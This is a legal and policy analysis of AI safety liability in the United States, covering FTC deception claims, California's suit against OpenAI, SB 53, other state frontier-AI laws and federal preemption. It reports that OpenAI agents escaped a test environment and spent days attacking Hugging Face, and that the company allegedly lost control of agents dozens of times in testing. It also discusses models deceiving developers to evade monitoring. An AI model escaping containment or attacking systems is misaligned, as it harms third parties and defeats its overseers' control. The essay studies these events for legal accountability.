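The FTC would have a good case. The statement was specific and false on the day of release, and the developer addressed it to buyers who had reason to care. The agency could seek an order requiring the developer to restore the screening or stop advertising it, though the order would probably not cover the cost of the pumps.

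The water company could recover its losses by suing for negligence, if it can prove its case. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly accept that defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and this developer's own framework lists hacking as a danger. The framework also helps to prove breach, since the developer had a working safeguard and turned it off. Causation is harder to prove, because the water company has to show that the criminal used this model and that the screening would probably have stopped the attack. The developer holds most of the records that could prove either point, and it may argue that the criminal could have done the same with a rival's model.

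If the developer had instead announced the day before the release that it was ending the screening, the FTC would have little case. The water company's case would hardly change, because the developer would have taken no more care with a dangerous release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

While the FTC has held back, states have sued under their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October. Those suits mostly concern harm to people who use ChatGPT, especially children. California's suit is more relevant to frontier safety promises, because it concerns how OpenAI tests its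 models.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It arises from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking the platform. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

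The state relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community and lets a state ask a court to end the danger without first finding an injured person to bring the suit. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, but the ban on "unlawful" practices could let the state rely on a breach of another statute.

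According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to hold them. The complaint calls these statements misleading, and a false public statement can be deceptive in itself. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. Breaching an unpublished policy misleads nobody, but it may show that OpenAI knew what precautions it needed. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention the White House or Seoul commitments, so the state seems to be relying on what OpenAI said about its own practices rather than the joint promises.

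Lawfare does not appear to have published an analysis of the suit in its first weeks, but the facts are close to those its writers imagined in 2024. One hypothetical case in van der Merwe and colleagues involves a computer worm that escapes from a developer's test environment and damages machines around the world. The real attack did much less damage. Porcaro described the data that the agents were then known to have taken as fairly benign, mainly answers to a test of hacking ability. An ordinary tort suit might therefore recover little, and Weil designed his punitive damages proposal for this situation. California's nuisance claim addresses the same problem by asking the court to have the danger removed rather than to award damages for it.

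How far a court will go is uncertain. American courts disagree about using public nuisance against companies in this way. A California appeals court upheld such a claim against former makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This might help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI described them misleadingly.

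Private groups have brought similar claims. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the same attack in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November, four advocacy groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute Bonta used (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property through the conduct they complain of. The attorney general does not, so his case is more likely to reach the question of whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

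No ruling in California's case was known by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (23 November 2026) describes only Bonta's accusations. If the case goes ahead, the wording of OpenAI's assurances will matter. The company can argue that "robust" monitoring is too vague to be false. That argument would be harder to make about a statement that its staff watched every test, if the state can show that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

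## State laws that turn promises into duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, penalizes developers for breaking their safety promises, whereas in a negligence or deception case a broken promise is only evidence. Lam Tran, a graduate student at Georgetown University, argued in *Governing Frontier AI* (2025), a Lawfare article published the following month, that the law formalizes what a few developers already did voluntarily and compels the others to do it too. Tran named Anthropic as a company that already published detailed risk assessments, and xAI as one whose safety testing critics had called opaque. The legislature made much the same argument in the statute, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. It found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect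 the public.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. According to Tran, his first, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Gluck (2024) reported in Lawfare, in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had fought it.

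Tran writes that Newsom objected to a blanket restriction on all uses of frontier AI and thought the bill did not fit the pace of technological change. Newsom (2024) makes both points in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, but he also objects, which Tran omits, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed, still selects models by the computing power used in training, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. That objection therefore applies more strongly to SB 53 than to SB 1047, so perhaps he was more troubled by how much SB 1047 required than by whom it covered.

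After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow their June 2025 report more closely. He also made concessions to opponents, which are listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days before passage. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Tran calls the result a pragmatic compromise, but much of what it removed would have helped outsiders check on companies or punish them.

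### What the law fixes and what the company chooses

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, though Tran at one point describes this duty without the revenue limit. The penalty clause also covers only these large developers.

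A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

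Because a company must "comply with" its framework, it breaks state law if it stops following the framework, even if nobody has been hurt and no customer has read the document.

The company still decides what its framework requires. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards that apply above them. It can apparently forgo outside testing if it describes that approach, and it does not have to include a rule for stopping. This limits Tran's claim that the law extends good practice to the rest of the industry. If a framework lists thresholds that the company "may" use, as in the xAI framework that METR compared, a legal duty to follow them adds very little.

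SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, the state does not have to connect the statement to anyone's decision to buy.

### Breaking a framework and rewriting it

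Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to screen every request to its best model for attempts to get help with biological weapons, but releases a new model with the screening off without changing the framework. California's attorney general can sue the developer for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its framework. The developer must also publish a report with each release, summarizing the steps it took to fulfil the framework. If it falsely claims in the report that the screening is running, it commits a second violation, but leaving the screening out may alert the attorney general to the first.

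A developer that has promised to screen requests could delete the promise, explain that its competitors do not screen requests, publish the new framework and then release the same model without breaking the law. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, but sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. The public faces the same unscreened model as it would if the developer had broken its promise. The law adds only a public explanation, which may embarrass the company and would give a plaintiff useful evidence in a later negligence suit.

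On one reading, the 30 days also let a company change its framework privately, release the model and tell the public a month later. The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, so the old promise binds it until the new text appears. The statute does not settle the point. In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The statute's rule on changes would not have prevented this, since Anthropic published both the new policy and its reasons.

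Whether SB 53 applies also depends on what the developer promised. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but in the earlier water company example, a human criminal carried out the attack. A developer could therefore argue that a promise to screen requests from human hackers falls outside the framework that the law enforces. Even if the promise were covered, the water company could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

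The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune). The attorney general does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 for this by early December. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. This maximum applies to each violation, but the statute does not explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost a company $1 million or many times that.

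### Incidents, evidence and whistleblowers

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring is the only category that requires no actual harm, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue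 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm as part of their concessions to opponents. This limit undercuts the purpose of reporting, since near misses can warn a regulator before anyone is harmed.

Christopher David LaRoche (2026) pointed out a related weakness in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, published in Lawfare two months after the attack. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Under California's SB 53, a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The office must review the reports, but the statute gives it no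 express power to inspect logs, which may be the only way to establish what happened in an attack by hundreds of software agents. The attorney general can demand records in an investigation, but the company may have already deleted them.

Employees could supply some of what the reports leave out. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law, including a breach of the company's framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and board members. An engineer on another team who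 notices that the screening is off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Who checks that companies comply

The advocacy group ARI makes a broader objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that description, since it came from an outside group. The complaint concerned a missing document, which is easier for outsiders to notice than a badly run test.

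Defenders reply that the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. They accept that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group that proposed this approach and now works at Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that yearly framework reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a continuous feedback loop. That is a fair response to the criticism that the law is a one-off exercise, but it does not answer ARI's objection, because companies write all of those documents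 themselves.

California has since moved towards verification without requiring it. The legislature passed two bills on auditing in August 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In a later lawsuit over AI harm, such an audit would be relevant to the company's liability but would not decide it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but developers do not have to use one. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to go further, including through mandatory verification and kill switches. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that contained versions of both.

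Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Akerman notes that this draws on private auditors' expertise, which the state may lack. The audits address ARI's complaint about verification, but they do not raise the standard. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework will give a good result to any company that keeps its promises, even if it promised little.

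### Different rules in different states

Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, warning of duplicate reporting and less innovation. Every additional state law seems to strengthen that argument. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

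The differences between the state laws are manageable so far. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, call the differences between those two states' laws minor but meaningful, and give more weight to their convergence. Amendments to the New York law gave it the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can meet the different deadlines by working to the shortest one, and it can hire one auditor for Illinois and show the results elsewhere. Compliance would be much harder if one state required what another prohibited, but these three laws do not appear to conflict in that way.

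OpenAI has also changed its position. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI was under heavy criticism and had obvious reasons to sound cooperative, but the request makes it harder for the company to argue that the existing law requires too much.

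### Federal attempts to displace state law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would settle the matter more abruptly. In mid-2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

President Trump tried another approach in December 2025 with an executive order directing federal agencies to work against state laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order itself invalidates no state law. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge state laws in court, partly on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. The task force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts wrote,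 around March. In November, Moses still listed California's laws among the task force's targets.

According to Isabel Arroyo's summary for Lawfare, the order also directs the FTC's chair to target state laws that require "alterations" of a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that if a state makes a company change an accurate answer, the changed answer deceives the user, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which overrides it. This might work against a law that requires a model to adjust its answers to avoid discrimination, though a court would first have to agree that the original answer was true and the adjusted one misleading. The theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents and follow them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen withholds a truthful answer, but it deceives nobody, and the company chose that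 safeguard itself. It is odd that the administration wants to use the ban on deception against state laws, since the same ban could hold companies to their promises.

The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves. It argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That is right about the president acting alone but slightly too broad about agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. The FTC would have to show that a ban on deceptive business practices gives it that power over AI safety laws, which looks difficult.

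Congress could preempt the state laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53 but not ordinary negligence law, because negligence law applies to everyone. A safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

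Congress had not enacted any such ban by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) predict in Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

Tran describes SB 53 as allowing a "cooperative AI federalism" in which California can accept compliance with federal rules as compliance with its own, even if Congress preempts nothing. The statute's mechanism for this covers only incident reporting. A company that fully met a new federal standard would still need a framework under SB 53 and would still have to follow it. For incident reporting, though, the mechanism is stronger than Tran's summary suggests. California may designate federal guidance as well as federal law, and a company that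 chooses this route violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet the guidance. If California designated a voluntary federal reporting standard, that standard would become enforceable in California against any company that opted in.
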